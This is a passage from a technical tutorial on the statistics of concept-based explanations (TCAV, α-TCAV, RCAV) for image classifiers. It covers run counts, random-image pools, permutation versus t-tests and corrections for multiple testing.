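They therefore recommend several runs with a modest *N* for a stable TCAV score, but they don't say what value counts as modest. If the analyst needs the vector itself, for example to steer a network's output by adding the CAV to its activations, they recommend using all the random images to compute one difference-of-means CAV. In their experiments, doubling the number of runs took only about 1.5 times as long.

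A small pilot can determine how many runs are enough. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores in the pilot and *e* is the standard error the analyst wants for the mean, the number of runs is

s = σ² ÷ e²

In the zebra example, the ten striped runs had a standard deviation of 0.08, so their mean has a standard error of 0.025. Reducing that to 0.01 would take 64 runs. The 30 runs that Nicolson and colleagues use by default would give about 0.015, and the 500 that Kim and colleagues typically use would give less than 0.004. These standard errors reflect only the variation from the random images. With a fixed concept set, adding runs makes the mean converge to the score for those particular concept images, and the p-value keeps shrinking.

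### The case against splitting the budget

Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting the images changes the score itself as well as its variance. In their simple model of a single input's sensitivity, the estimate follows a normal distribution around the true value μ with variance σ²/N, where *N* is now the total number of examples used to compute the CAV and σ² is the variance that one example would contribute. The estimate is then positive with probability Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u.

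Suppose √N μ/σ is 2 when one CAV uses all the examples. The input then counts as positive with probability Φ(2), or 0.98. If the analyst splits the examples into four batches, one per run, √N is halved and the probability falls to Φ(1), or 0.84. With 16 batches it is Φ(0.5), or 0.69. The input's average score moves towards the neutral value of 0.5 even though the network and the concept haven't changed. More runs of the same size would estimate the lower average more precisely but wouldn't raise it.

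Splitting the examples into smaller batches can only move a single input's average towards 0.5, but it can move a whole class's average past 0.5 because weak sensitivities change sign more often than strong ones. Suppose 60 of 100 zebra images have weakly positive sensitivities to stripes and 40 have strongly negative ones. A precise CAV gives a score of 0.60. If the smaller batches turn each weak positive sensitivity negative in 40 percent of the runs and don't change the sign of the strong ones, the mean score is 0.36, which would suggest that stripes count against the zebra class.

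This is a drawback of Wenkmann and Garreau's advice, and an experiment that measures only variance can't detect it. An analyst who uses several runs can check for it by doubling *N* and seeing whether the mean score changes. If it does, *N* is too small. For the same reason, scores from studies with different values of *N* are not directly comparable. The random concepts in a test should also have the same *N* as the concept itself.

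### Replacing the sign with a smooth function

Schnoor and colleagues propose α-TCAV, which spends the whole budget on one CAV and replaces the sign by a smooth function:

α-TCAV score = average of Φ(α · S(x)) over the class inputs

Inputs with strongly positive sensitivities still contribute nearly 1 and those with strongly negative sensitivities nearly 0, but those with sensitivities near zero now contribute about 0.5. The parameter α controls how sharp the transition is. The score approaches standard TCAV as α grows, and every input's contribution approaches 0.5 as α shrinks towards zero.

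They single out two values of α:

α† = √N ÷ σ

α* = √(N ÷ (s − 1)) ÷ σ

The calibrated setting, α†, divides the sensitivity by its standard error. α* gives the same average score as *s* separate runs on the same budget, but needs only one CAV.

The standard error τ differs between inputs, so in practice Schnoor and colleagues compute it for each one. They then average Φ(κ · S/τ) over the class, with κ = 1 for the calibrated score and κ = 1/√(s − 1) for the score that matches *s* runs. For a difference-of-means CAV, τ can be computed without refitting. The sensitivity S is the difference between the average positions of the concept images and the random images along the input's gradient, and the covariance formula gives the standard error of that difference. S/τ is therefore Welch's t for the two groups of images, computed separately for each zebra image.

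The five zebra images from the earlier example show the effect. Suppose the CAV's two entries vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then τ is 0.2 times the length of the gradient. Suppose also that *s* is 5, which makes the matching κ 0.5.

| Zebra image | S | τ | S/τ | Standard TCAV | κ = 1 | κ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 4.9 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
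| 2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.22 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Score | | | | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

If another draw of examples changed the sensitivity of image 2 from 0.2 to −0.2, the standard score would fall from 0.80 to 0.60, but the calibrated score only from 0.75 to 0.65.

Under the normal model, the α* score never has a larger variance than the mean of *s* runs, either for a single input or for a whole class. Given the pooled CAV, the α* score equals the average result over all the ways the batches could have turned out, so the random split into batches adds no variance. For a neutral input (μ = 0), its variance is two thirds that of the mean when *s* is 2, and the ratio falls to 2/π, or about 64 percent, as *s* grows. The proof assumes that the covariance of the CAV is known.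 In practice the analyst has to estimate it, and the exact guarantee may then fail.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs labelled with the birds' attributes. They kept a ResNet-18 image classifier fixed, trained a new final part on top of it three times with different random seeds, and scored ten attributes for ten bird classes. They used budgets of 40, 160 and 400 examples, drew the examples 250 times at each setting, and compared the α-TCAV scores with standard TCAV and with the mean of five batches. As the theory predicts, the α* score had the lowest variance and stayed close to the five-batch mean, while standard TCAV varied most. The ranking of the attributes hardly changed, so an analyst who only wants to know which attribute matters most gains little from the new score.

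The comparison puts the method of several runs at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Schnoor and colleagues divide the whole budget into batches. At the smallest budget, each CAV rests on only eight examples. In the standard test, every run uses the full concept set and only the random images are divided. Splitting then reduces precision less, but the runs no longer show any variation from the concept examples.

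### A posterior probability is not a p-value

For a single input, the calibrated score is the posterior probability that the concept's true effect, μ, is positive, given the data. Schnoor and colleagues compute it with a flat prior, which treats all values of μ as equally plausible in advance. For example, if S/τ is 1.64, the posterior probability is 0.95 and the one-sided p-value is 0.05. The two add up to 1, but the p-value is the probability of getting a ratio at least this large if μ were 0, rather than a probability about μ itself.

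The flat prior gives no weight to μ being exactly zero, which is the null hypothesis of a significance test. An analyst who expects most concepts to make little or no difference should therefore regard a score of 0.95 as too confident. If μ is zero, an input's calibrated score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 0.95 in 5 percent of analyses, as often as a p-value falls below 0.05.

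The score of a class is an average of these probabilities, not the probability that the concept matters for the class. An average of 0.5 could mean that the effect of stripes is uncertain for every zebra image, or that stripes clearly count toward the class in half of the images and against it in the other half. The errors in the probabilities are also correlated, because all of them depend on one CAV. To find out whether a class score of 0.75 is significant, the analyst still has to put random concepts through the same formula and see how often they score at least as high.

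### The pool behind the random sets

Every method described so far takes the pool of random images as given. Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of this pool "rather arbitrary" and point out that the CAV depends strongly on it. Any change in the pool's mean activation directly changes a difference-of-means CAV.

In the zebra example, the striped images average (5, 4), the random images average (1, 1) and the score is 0.8. If the analyst takes the random images from another source, they might average (6, 1) instead. The difference between the striped and random averages is then (−1, 3), and the CAV is about (−0.32, 0.95). Only two of the five zebra images have a positive sensitivity, so the score is 0.4. A larger *N* or more runs would make the analyst more certain of each pool's score, but the two scores would still differ.

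Schnoor and colleagues designed an attack on the method to show how bad this problem could get. They chose in advance whether the sensitivities of each of three image classes should be positive or negative, then searched for a CAV that gave as many images as possible the chosen sign. In a ResNet-18 classifier, they could push the classes' scores towards 0 or 1. Because the attack works directly on the activations and looks for the worst case, it shows that the scores can be manipulated, but it doesn't measure how far they would move if an analyst swapped one ordinary collection of photographs for another.

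In the bird experiment, Schnoor and colleagues computed a reference CAV for each attribute in two ways. The pooled version compares all birds that have the attribute with all birds that lack it. Because an attribute is more common in some species than in others, this CAV partly reflects differences between species. The balanced version compares birds with and without the attribute within each species, then averages over the species. The share of images with a positive sensitivity often differed considerably between the two versions. For some of the smooth scores, the error measured against the balanced version rose slightly as the budget grew, because the extra examples made the CAV a more precise estimate of the pooled direction.

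Drawing new random sets from the same pool can't reveal this kind of dependence or the error that comes from the pool's limited size. In Wenkmann and Garreau's image experiments, 50 runs of 300 images draw 15,000 times from a pool of 1,000, so each image appears about 15 times. The mean of many such runs approaches the score for those 1,000 images, and a different 1,000 could give a slightly different value. An analyst can check for both problems by repeating the whole test with a second pool from another plausible source and reporting both results.

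## Choosing the chance baseline: t-tests against permutation tests

The p-value of a t-test depends on the number of runs, which the analyst chooses. Suppose a concept's scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the analyst tests them against 0.5. Only the number of runs changes from row to row.

| Runs | Standard error | t | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
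| 30 | 0.018 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 2.1 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 3.0 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 0.0045 | 6.7 | below 0.000000001 |

For the same network, concept and average score, an analyst who makes 30 runs, the default of Nicolson and colleagues, would report no significant effect, while one who makes 500, as Kim and colleagues typically do, would report a highly significant one. Because t grows with the square root of the number of runs, any mean other than exactly 0.5 becomes significant with enough runs. With the same standard deviation, a mean of 0.51 needs just under 390 runs to reach significance.

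These runs share one concept set, so they are not independent evidence about stripes. Adding runs does not increase the number of concept examples. In most experiments, collecting more data does enlarge the sample, and a test should then detect smaller effects.

### Meaningless concepts also pass the t-test

At a threshold of 0.05, a sound test should reject about 5 percent of random concepts. We can work out what the t-test does in a simple case, a difference-of-means CAV at a layer after which the network is linear. Each run then scores 1 if the average activation of the concept images lies further along the gradient than that of the random images, and 0 otherwise.

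A meaningless concept can be made by drawing 50 random images once and using the same images in every run. If their average lies at the 80th percentile of such averages, 80 percent of new random sets will fall below it, and the mean score will approach 0.8 as the number of runs grows. Because the 50 images were drawn at random, every percentile is equally likely, so the concept's long-run mean score can be anything from 0 to 1.

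With ten runs, the t-test against 0.5 rejects the null hypothesis if the concept scores 1 in at most one run or at least nine. For a random concept, each count from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so the test rejects the null hypothesis for 4 in 11 random concepts, or 36 percent. With 500 runs, it does so for 91 percent.

Comparing the concept's scores with a list of random-concept scores reduces false positives only a little. If the random scores average exactly 0.5, Welch's test finds 18 percent of meaningless concepts significant with ten runs on each side and 88 percent with 500. At earlier layers, the long-run means of random concepts may lie closer to 0.5, so it takes more runs to reach such rates, but the rates still rise with the number of runs.

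### Different from the average, or unusual?

A t-test can check whether the mean score of these particular concept images differs from the chance mean. Most analysts instead want to know whether the score would be unusual for a meaningless set of images.

The answers can be very different. In the earlier example, ten striped runs averaged 0.80, ten random-concept runs averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.00007. If each random run used a different random concept, 0.15 describes the spread of random concepts' scores, and 0.80 lies two standard deviations above their mean. If the scores are roughly normal, about 5 percent of random concepts would score at least that far from the mean in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.05. This p-value is larger because the calculation divides 0.30 by the spread of the scores, 0.15, whereas Welch's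 test divides it by the standard error of the difference between the means, 0.054.

Even a p-value of 0.05 is too low, because ten random concepts give only a rough estimate of the mean and spread. Allowing for this raises the p-value to about 0.09. If all ten random runs used the same random concept, the spread of 0.15 reflects only the variation between runs, and the analyst can't tell how unusual a score of 0.80 is.

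Adding random concepts makes the estimate of the p-value more precise but doesn't drive it towards zero. If 5 percent of all possible random concepts have scores at least as extreme as the score for stripes, the share in a random sample will centre on 0.05 whether the sample has 100 concepts or 1,000. Its standard error will be about 0.02 with 100 concepts and about 0.007 with 1,000.

### Treating random concepts like the real one

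The comparison is still mismatched because the striped score of 0.80 is an average over ten runs, while each random score comes from a single run and so contains more noise from the choice of random images. The extra noise widens the null distribution and hides real effects. The analyst can remove it by averaging each random concept's score over ten runs too.

1. Draw *M* random concepts, each the size of the concept set, from images that don't appear in the *n* random sets.
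2. Score every random concept against the same *n* random sets as the striped concept, with the same layer, classifier and class images.
3. Average the *n* scores of each random concept. The *M* averages form the null distribution.
4. Count how many averages are at least as far from the chance value as the average for stripes.

Suppose the scores of a random concept vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.08, as those of stripes do. Variation between runs then accounts for 0.0064 of the single-run variance of 0.0225 (0.15²), and differences between random concepts account for the other 0.0161. Averaging over ten runs divides only the variance between runs by ten, so the standard deviation falls from 0.15 to 0.13 and the p-value for stripes from 0.05 to 0.02. Further runs hardly change the result, because they can't reduce the differences between random concepts. With 500 runs per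 concept, the p-value would be 0.018.

With 999 random concepts and ten runs, the analyst must fit almost 10,000 CAVs, which is manageable with difference-of-means CAVs. Finding enough images can be harder, because 999 separate sets of 50 require 49,950 images.

Nicolson and colleagues need fewer random sets because they pair the sets with one another. Thirty sets can form 435 pairs, but pairs that share a set have correlated scores, so the 435 pairs contain less information than 435 separate random concepts. A t-test that treated the pairs as independent would overstate its precision.

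### The permutation test step by step

Pfau and colleagues get their null distribution from the images the analyst already has. The basic test, for one CAV, works as follows.

1. Put the concept images and the comparison images through the network and store their activations.
2. Fit a CAV with the true labels, compute its score, and record how far the score is from 0.5.
3. Shuffle the labels, keeping the same number of "concept" and "comparison" images.
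4. Fit a new CAV to the shuffled labels with the same settings and compute its score over the same class images.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 *M* times, and let *b* be the number of shuffled scores at least as far from 0.5 as the real one.
6. Compute the p-value:

p = (b + 1) ÷ (M + 1)

Adding 1 to both b and M counts the true labelling along with the shuffled ones. If the labels are meaningless, the true labelling is one of M + 1 equally arbitrary labellings, so the probability that it ranks among the b + 1 most extreme is (b + 1) ÷ (M + 1).

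Pfau and colleagues use b ÷ M, which gives zero when no shuffled score is as extreme as the real one. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains that this is wrong because a complete list of labellings would include the true one, so the p-value could never be zero. Sampling only some of the labellings can't lower that limit. The paper estimates that published permutation p-values are usually too small by about 1/M.

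With 500 permutations, the choice of formula hardly matters at a threshold of 0.05, but it does at 0.0005. An analyst who uses *b* ÷ M would reject whenever *b* is 0, which happens by chance about once in 501 tests, or four times as often as the threshold allows. With the correct formula, the p-value is at least 1/501, or 0.002, so the analyst can see that 500 permutations are too few.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the p-value (b + 1) ÷ (M + 1) is exact if no shuffle gives the same grouping as another shuffle or the true labelling. With 50 images in each group, there are about 10²⁹ possible labellings, so repeats are too unlikely to matter in practice.

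The analyst can also stop a permutation test early. With 500 permutations and a threshold of 0.05, the result can't be significant once 25 shuffled scores are as extreme as the real one. Pfau and colleagues stop as soon as a null result is certain and report that their method is about four times faster than TCAV on average. A test that stops early still shows whether the result is significant, but it doesn't give the p-value that all 500 permutations would have produced.

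### What the shuffled labels can and can't test

The permutation test is exact for the hypothesis that the concept and comparison images are interchangeable at the chosen layer. If a classifier can tell striped images from random ones with 90 percent accuracy on held-out images, that hypothesis is false, whether or not the network uses stripes to recognise zebras. The test therefore doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate of 5 percent for a concept that the layer represents but the network doesn't use to recognise the class. It may still do well, because the score depends on the class's gradients and not on how well the groups separate, but experiments are needed to check this.

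The null distribution also depends on the comparison images. Pfau and colleagues fit each CAV against other concepts of the same kind, such as stripes against dots and zigzags, so their shuffled sets mix different textures. If an analyst compares stripes with random photographs instead, the shuffled sets mix textures with photographs.

A permutation test can also miss a strong concept. When the analyst shuffles 50 striped and 50 random images into two equal groups, each group gets exactly 25 striped images only about one time in six. Any imbalance tilts the shuffled CAV towards stripes or away from them. If stripes are by far the largest difference between the images, many shuffled CAVs will be weak copies of the striped CAV or its reverse. The TCAV score uses only signs, so a weak copy scores as far from 0.5 as the original, and the p-value rises. Random concepts made of ordinary photographs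 largely avoid this problem because they contain few striped images.

If an analyst combines permutation with repeated runs by shuffling the labels separately in each of ten runs and averaging the scores, each average mixes ten different meaningless concepts. A spread of 0.15 between single shuffled scores would shrink to about 0.05, and the score of 0.80 would again look far above chance. The analyst can avoid this by pooling the 50 concept images with the 500 images from the ten random sets, drawing 50 as the shuffled concept, dividing the rest into ten sets, and using the same shuffled concept in all ten runs.

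### The evidence from negative controls

Pfau and colleagues' method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), changes the score as well as the test. RCAV replaces the gradient with a step of fixed length (10 in these experiments) along the CAV and records how much the network's probability for the class changes. The score for a class is the share of its images whose probability doesn't fall, minus 0.5, so 0 is neutral.

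The comparison of RCAV and TCAV used GoogLeNet at five evenly spaced layers, with textures as negative controls for the shark and colours for the apron. Without a correction for multiple tests, RCAV gave significant results in 13 percent of the texture tests and 5 percent of the colour tests, while TCAV with its t-test gave them in 100 percent of both. A Bonferroni correction lowered RCAV's rates to zero and left TCAV's at 100 percent.

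That comparison can't separate the effects of the new test and the new score, so they also combined each score with three null distributions: one from shuffled labels, one from vectors drawn at random in the activation space, and the t-test's. These are the uncorrected false-positive rates for textures and sharks.

| Null distribution | RCAV score | TCAV score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
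| Uniformly random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Replacing the t-test with the permutation test reduced the rate by 80 percentage points for RCAV and 40 for TCAV. Pfau and colleagues say this is because the null scores aren't normally distributed and the t-test underestimates their variance.

Random vectors came in between. They are quicker to produce than shuffled CAVs because they need no classifier, but they imitate CAVs poorly. This is probably because a CAV fitted to real images, even mislabelled ones, follows the directions in which activations vary, while a uniformly random vector spreads over thousands of directions in which they barely vary.

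These percentages probably come from only 15 tests, since the table covers three textures at five layers and every figure in it is a multiple of 1/15. If so, RCAV with shuffled labels gave 2 false positives in 15, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 40 percent. With the t-test it gave 14 in 15, and the interval starts at 68 percent. The t-test's failure is too large to be explained by the small sample, but the permutation test may or may not keep false positives to 5 percent. The real uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest, because the tests share a network and a class.

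Some of the "false" positives may also be real, since the tests are two-sided and bold stripes might well make a network less likely to predict a smooth grey shark. If so, some of TCAV's 60 percent are correct detections that RCAV missed. An untrained network would give a more reliable comparison, but Pfau and colleagues doubt that such results apply to trained networks.

A test that rarely rejects the null hypothesis also has a low false-positive rate, so the permutation test needs evidence of power as well. To provide it, they repeated two of Kim and colleagues' experiments. Every result was significant under TCAV, while under RCAV concepts were significant at some layers but not at others. The RCAV result looks more informative, but there is no known truth to check it against, and they leave open whether GoogLeNet uses zigzags to recognise zebras.

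They did build data with a known truth, but used it only to compare the two scores on single images. In one case they raised the contrast of cancerous tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes, trained a network on them, and measured how its predictions changed when they altered the contrast by 3 percent. RCAV correctly identified which of two images was more sensitive to contrast 92 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for TCAV and 50 percent for guessing. On pictures of clothes with artificial textures, RCAV was right 64 percent of the time and TCAV 53 percent. These results favour the RCAV score, but the permutation test has still not been tried on a network whose use of a concept is known, or on a newer type of network than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

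### What researchers have used since

These experiments seem to have no published replication or rebuttal, and the t-test is still common. *FastCAV* (2025), which presents a faster way to compute CAVs, follows Kim and colleagues in marking CAVs that aren't significant. Nicolson and colleagues cite Pfau and colleagues but use Welch's t-test.

In *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model*, Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) studied a network that classifies recordings of the brain's electrical activity, using 50 random concepts and up to 40 examples per concept. They replaced the t-test with the Mann-Whitney test because the TCAV scores were clearly not normally distributed. The Mann-Whitney test ranks all the scores together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher.

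A rank-based test such as Mann-Whitney doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed, but its p-value still depends on the number of runs. Suppose two lists of normally distributed scores average 0.53 and 0.50, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. A typical Mann-Whitney p-value would be about 0.5 with ten runs in each list and about 0.000004 with 500.

Even so, their results show that a test based on runs doesn't always reject. For a network that detects movements of the left fist, activity in the primary visual cortex was not significant at any of five layers, in either half of the brain, after a Bonferroni correction, as one would expect for a movement task. So Pfau and colleagues' rate of 100 percent does not hold everywhere, although using 50 runs rather than 500 also makes a non-significant result much more likely.

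### Why sign-based scores lose power near the output

A permutation test can err in the other direction at late layers. If everything after the layer is linear, every score is 0 or 1, so all the shuffled scores are as far from 0.5 as the real one. Then *b* equals *M* and the p-value is 1, however strongly the network relies on the concept. A t-test instead gives a p-value of 0 if the concept scores 1 in every run.

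The test loses power gradually, because the signs within a class agree more as the gradients become more alike. Pfau and colleagues observed that scores move steadily further from neutral in layers nearer the output, where the rest of the network is closer to linear. As a simple model of the effect on the test, suppose a class has 100 images whose sensitivities to a random CAV are normally distributed around zero, with the same correlation between every pair.

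| Correlation between sensitivities | p-value of a score of 0.80 | p-value of a score of 1.00 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, random concepts are equally likely to get any score from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.80 is unremarkable. At 0.9, even a perfect score is weak evidence. At 1, half the random concepts score 0 and half score 1. This split gives the largest variance possible for a number between 0 and 1, a limit that Schnoor and colleagues point out for scores in general.

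Choosing a layer involves a trade-off between concept separation and statistical power. Nicolson and colleagues concentrate on later layers partly because they found that classifiers tend to separate concepts better there. They leave out any layer with only linear steps after it, such as the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. The layer before it may still have little power, which the analyst can check by plotting the null scores. If most random concepts score below 0.1 or above 0.9, no TCAV score at that layer can be significant.

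A score that uses the size of the sensitivities can recover some of the lost power. Suppose the gradient is (2, 1) for every zebra image and the striped CAV is (0.8, 0.6), as in the first zebra example. The sensitivity is then 2.2 for every image, close to the maximum of 2.24 for a CAV of length 1. About 11 percent of random directions in two dimensions give a sensitivity of at least 2.2 or at most -2.2, so the p-value is 0.11 instead of 1. Such close alignment would be much rarer in a layer with thousands of activations.

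The ratio S/τ from α-TCAV, which divides each sensitivity by its standard error, could also serve as the statistic in the permutation test. It can take any value even at a linear layer. It also makes strong concepts less likely to be missed, because a shuffled CAV that only weakly resembles the striped CAV gets a smaller ratio.

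## Correcting for many concepts, layers and classes

Even a valid test produces false positives at the rate the analyst has chosen, so running more tests produces more false positives. If an analyst tests 20 concepts that have no effect at a threshold of 0.05, and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Concept studies often run far more tests than that. Testing ten concepts at five layers of four networks takes 200 tests for a single class. If none of the concepts matters, about ten of those tests will be significant by chance.

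A correction for multiple tests makes the significance threshold stricter, and can control either of two error rates. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, where the share counts as zero if nothing is significant. If 2 of a study's 40 significant results are false positives, a family-wise error has occurred, but the share of false positives is only 5 percent. The FDR can't exceed the FWER, because the share is at most 1 and is above zero only if there is a false positive. Any method that keeps the FWER below 5 percent therefore also keeps the FDR below 5 percent.

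### Fixing the family before looking at the scores

The family is the set of tests whose errors the analyst wants to control together, and the claim determines which tests belong to it. If the analyst would report a significant result for any concept, at any layer, in any of the four networks, all 200 tests belong to the family. The table shows what happens to those 200 tests when the analyst divides 0.05 by a number smaller than 200, assuming the tests are independent and there are no real effects.

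| What the analyst counts | Number | Threshold | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 1 | 0.05 | 10 | over 99% |
| Two hypotheses | 2 | 0.025 | 5 | 99% |
| Concepts | 10 | 0.005 | 1 | 63% |
| Concepts and layers | 50 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Concepts, layers and networks | 200 | 0.00025 | 0.05 | 5% |

Kim and colleagues divide the significance threshold by two, without saying which two hypotheses they mean. They add that this is "to control the false discovery rate further", although the Bonferroni correction they use controls the FWER. The choice of two matters more than the wording, because they tried colours, textures, objects, genders and races as concepts, at every layer of GoogLeNet and some layers of a second network. Dividing by two halves the expected number of false positives, however many tests there are. Li divides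 by the number of concepts, which is enough when testing one layer and one class of one network.

The analyst should list the family of tests before computing any scores. The list should include every concept, layer, class and network, as well as any alternative versions of a concept set. Trying three photo collections for "striped" and keeping the one with the lowest p-value triples the number of tests for that concept. Nonsignificant tests should stay on the list, because dropping them and correcting only for the rest undoes much of the correction. For the same reason, the analyst should report how many concepts failed as well as which ones passed.

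Separate families of tests are reasonable for questions that stand on their own, such as when four hospitals each use a different network. But for someone who reads all four results together, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19 percent if each network has an FWER of 5 percent and the networks' tests are independent.

### Testing several layers and reporting the best one

Researchers often don't know in advance which layer represents a concept, so they test several. If they test five layers at the 0.05 level and the tests are independent, an irrelevant concept has a 23 percent chance of being significant in at least one. If a paper reports only the layer with the lowest p-value, and that value is 0.03, the probability of getting a value that low by chance in at least one of the five layers is about 0.14.

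Averaging only the significant layers can raise a concept's score. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) computes TCAV scores for the concept "dog" at the block layers of a ResNet-50 and at its output layer, rejects those with a p-value above 0.01, and averages the rest. Suppose the scores at five layers are 0.55, 0.48, 0.90, 0.52 and 0.45, and only the third is significant. This method would give 0.90, while the average of all five is 0.58.

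The choice of layer can decide whether a concept appears to count for or against a class. Nicolson and colleagues measured how consistently a concept's significant scores for a class point in the same direction across layers. For 16 concepts and six classes at eight layers of a ResNet-50, the average consistency score was 0.87, but 13 of the 96 concept-class pairs scored below 0.5 and seven below 0.2. In a small network trained on artificial images, 158 of 690 pairs scored below 0.5. Pfau and colleagues found a consistent direction for six of their seven concepts and recommend testing multiple layers. Reporting only one layer hides any disagreement between layers, though such disagreement isn't always an error, since a network may use a concept differently at different stages.

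The analyst can include every layer's test in the family being corrected, or choose one layer without looking at the concept's scores for the class. Pfau and colleagues suggest choosing settings such as the layer so that the CAV is accurate and the null scores vary little. Neither criterion uses the real TCAV score. The analyst can also average the scores over a fixed set of layers and test the average once, using random concepts' scores averaged over the same layers as the null distribution.

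### Four correction procedures

All four procedures start with the family's *m* p-values, sorted from smallest to largest, and a target error rate α, here 0.05. The k-th smallest p-value has rank k.

Under the Bonferroni correction, a p-value is significant if it is at or below α/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. This controls the FWER however the tests depend on each other, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If each of the *m* tests has a probability of at most α/*m* of giving a false positive, the sum is at most α.

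Holm's procedure controls the FWER under the same conditions but is less strict.

1. Compare the smallest p-value with α/m.
2. If it passes, compare the second smallest with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that fails. That test and all the later ones are not significant.

Holm's procedure can raise the threshold and still keep the probability of any false positive at or below α. Suppose *m₀* of the concepts are irrelevant. When the procedure reaches the first of these, all *m₀* are still in the list, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of them to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less, which happens with probability at most α. Every concept that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under Holm, and sometimes others are too, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

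The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR.

1. Compare the p-value of rank k with kα/m, for every k.
2. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
3. Call the tests at that rank and all lower ranks significant.

If the analyst accepts every p-value up to *t*, at most about *mt* irrelevant concepts should be accepted. Dividing *mt* by the number of accepted tests estimates the share that is false, and the procedure accepts as many tests as it can while keeping that estimate at or below α. A p-value above its own threshold is still accepted if a larger p-value meets its threshold. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence, in which a low p-value in one test makes low p-values in others more likely.

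The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure controls the FDR under any dependence between tests. It follows the same steps as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure but divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. That sum is 2.93 for ten tests and 5.88 for 200.

Suppose an analyst tests ten concepts at one layer and gets the p-values in the table below. Each column gives the threshold for that rank.

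| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
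| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| Significant | 7 uncorrected | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Without a correction, seven of the ten concepts pass at 0.05. Bonferroni keeps two. Holm keeps a third, because its p-value of 0.006 is below 0.05/8, and stops at the next p-value, 0.012. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps six, because the estimated share of false discoveries is 10 × 0.028 ÷ 6, or 4.7 percent, at rank 6 and would rise to 5.9 percent at rank 7.

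Benjamini-Yekutieli keeps only one concept, fewer than Bonferroni, even though it controls the FDR, a more lenient error rate. With ten tests, its threshold is higher than Bonferroni's only from rank 3. Bonferroni and Holm also control the FDR however the tests depend on each other, so Benjamini-Yekutieli is useful only when the analyst expects many discoveries.

### Choosing between the two error rates

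Controlling the FWER is appropriate when a single false positive would invalidate the claim, such as a report that a skin-cancer classifier relies on ruler marks in the photographs. If the analyst is screening many concepts and will check the results again, controlling the FDR is more suitable.

An FDR of 5 percent applies to the whole list of discoveries, averaged over many studies, and not to a part of the list that someone picks out later. If six concepts pass Benjamini-Hochberg and a paper discusses only the two most surprising, those two may well be false more than 5 percent of the time.

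The result of an FDR correction also depends on which other tests are in the family. Suppose the analyst adds ten positive controls, concepts that are certain to matter, and their p-values are all close to zero. The family now has 20 tests, and the p-value of 0.041 moves from rank 7 to rank 17. Its threshold is now 17 × 0.05 ÷ 20, or 0.0425, so it passes, although the evidence for that concept hasn't changed. Madsen and colleagues include such controls when they use recordings of left-fist movements as a concept for the class "left fist movement". Including them only makes their Bonferroni correction stricter, but under Benjamini-Hochberg the controls should form a separate family.

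### When the tests share data

The tests in a concept study are rarely independent. Analysts usually compare all the concepts with the same random sets. With difference-of-means CAVs, an unusual random set shifts the vectors for stripes and dots by the same amount. If all the sets are the same size and vary equally, the errors in the two vectors have a correlation of 0.5. Related concepts such as stripes and zigzags also have similar CAVs, and layers of the same network process the same images.

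Dependence between tests doesn't change the expected number of false positives, but it makes them occur together. Suppose the 20 tests of irrelevant concepts were perfectly correlated. In 5 percent of studies all 20 would be significant, and in the rest none would be. The average would still be one false positive per study, but the FWER would be 5 percent instead of 64 percent. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0025 would be 20 times stricter than necessary.

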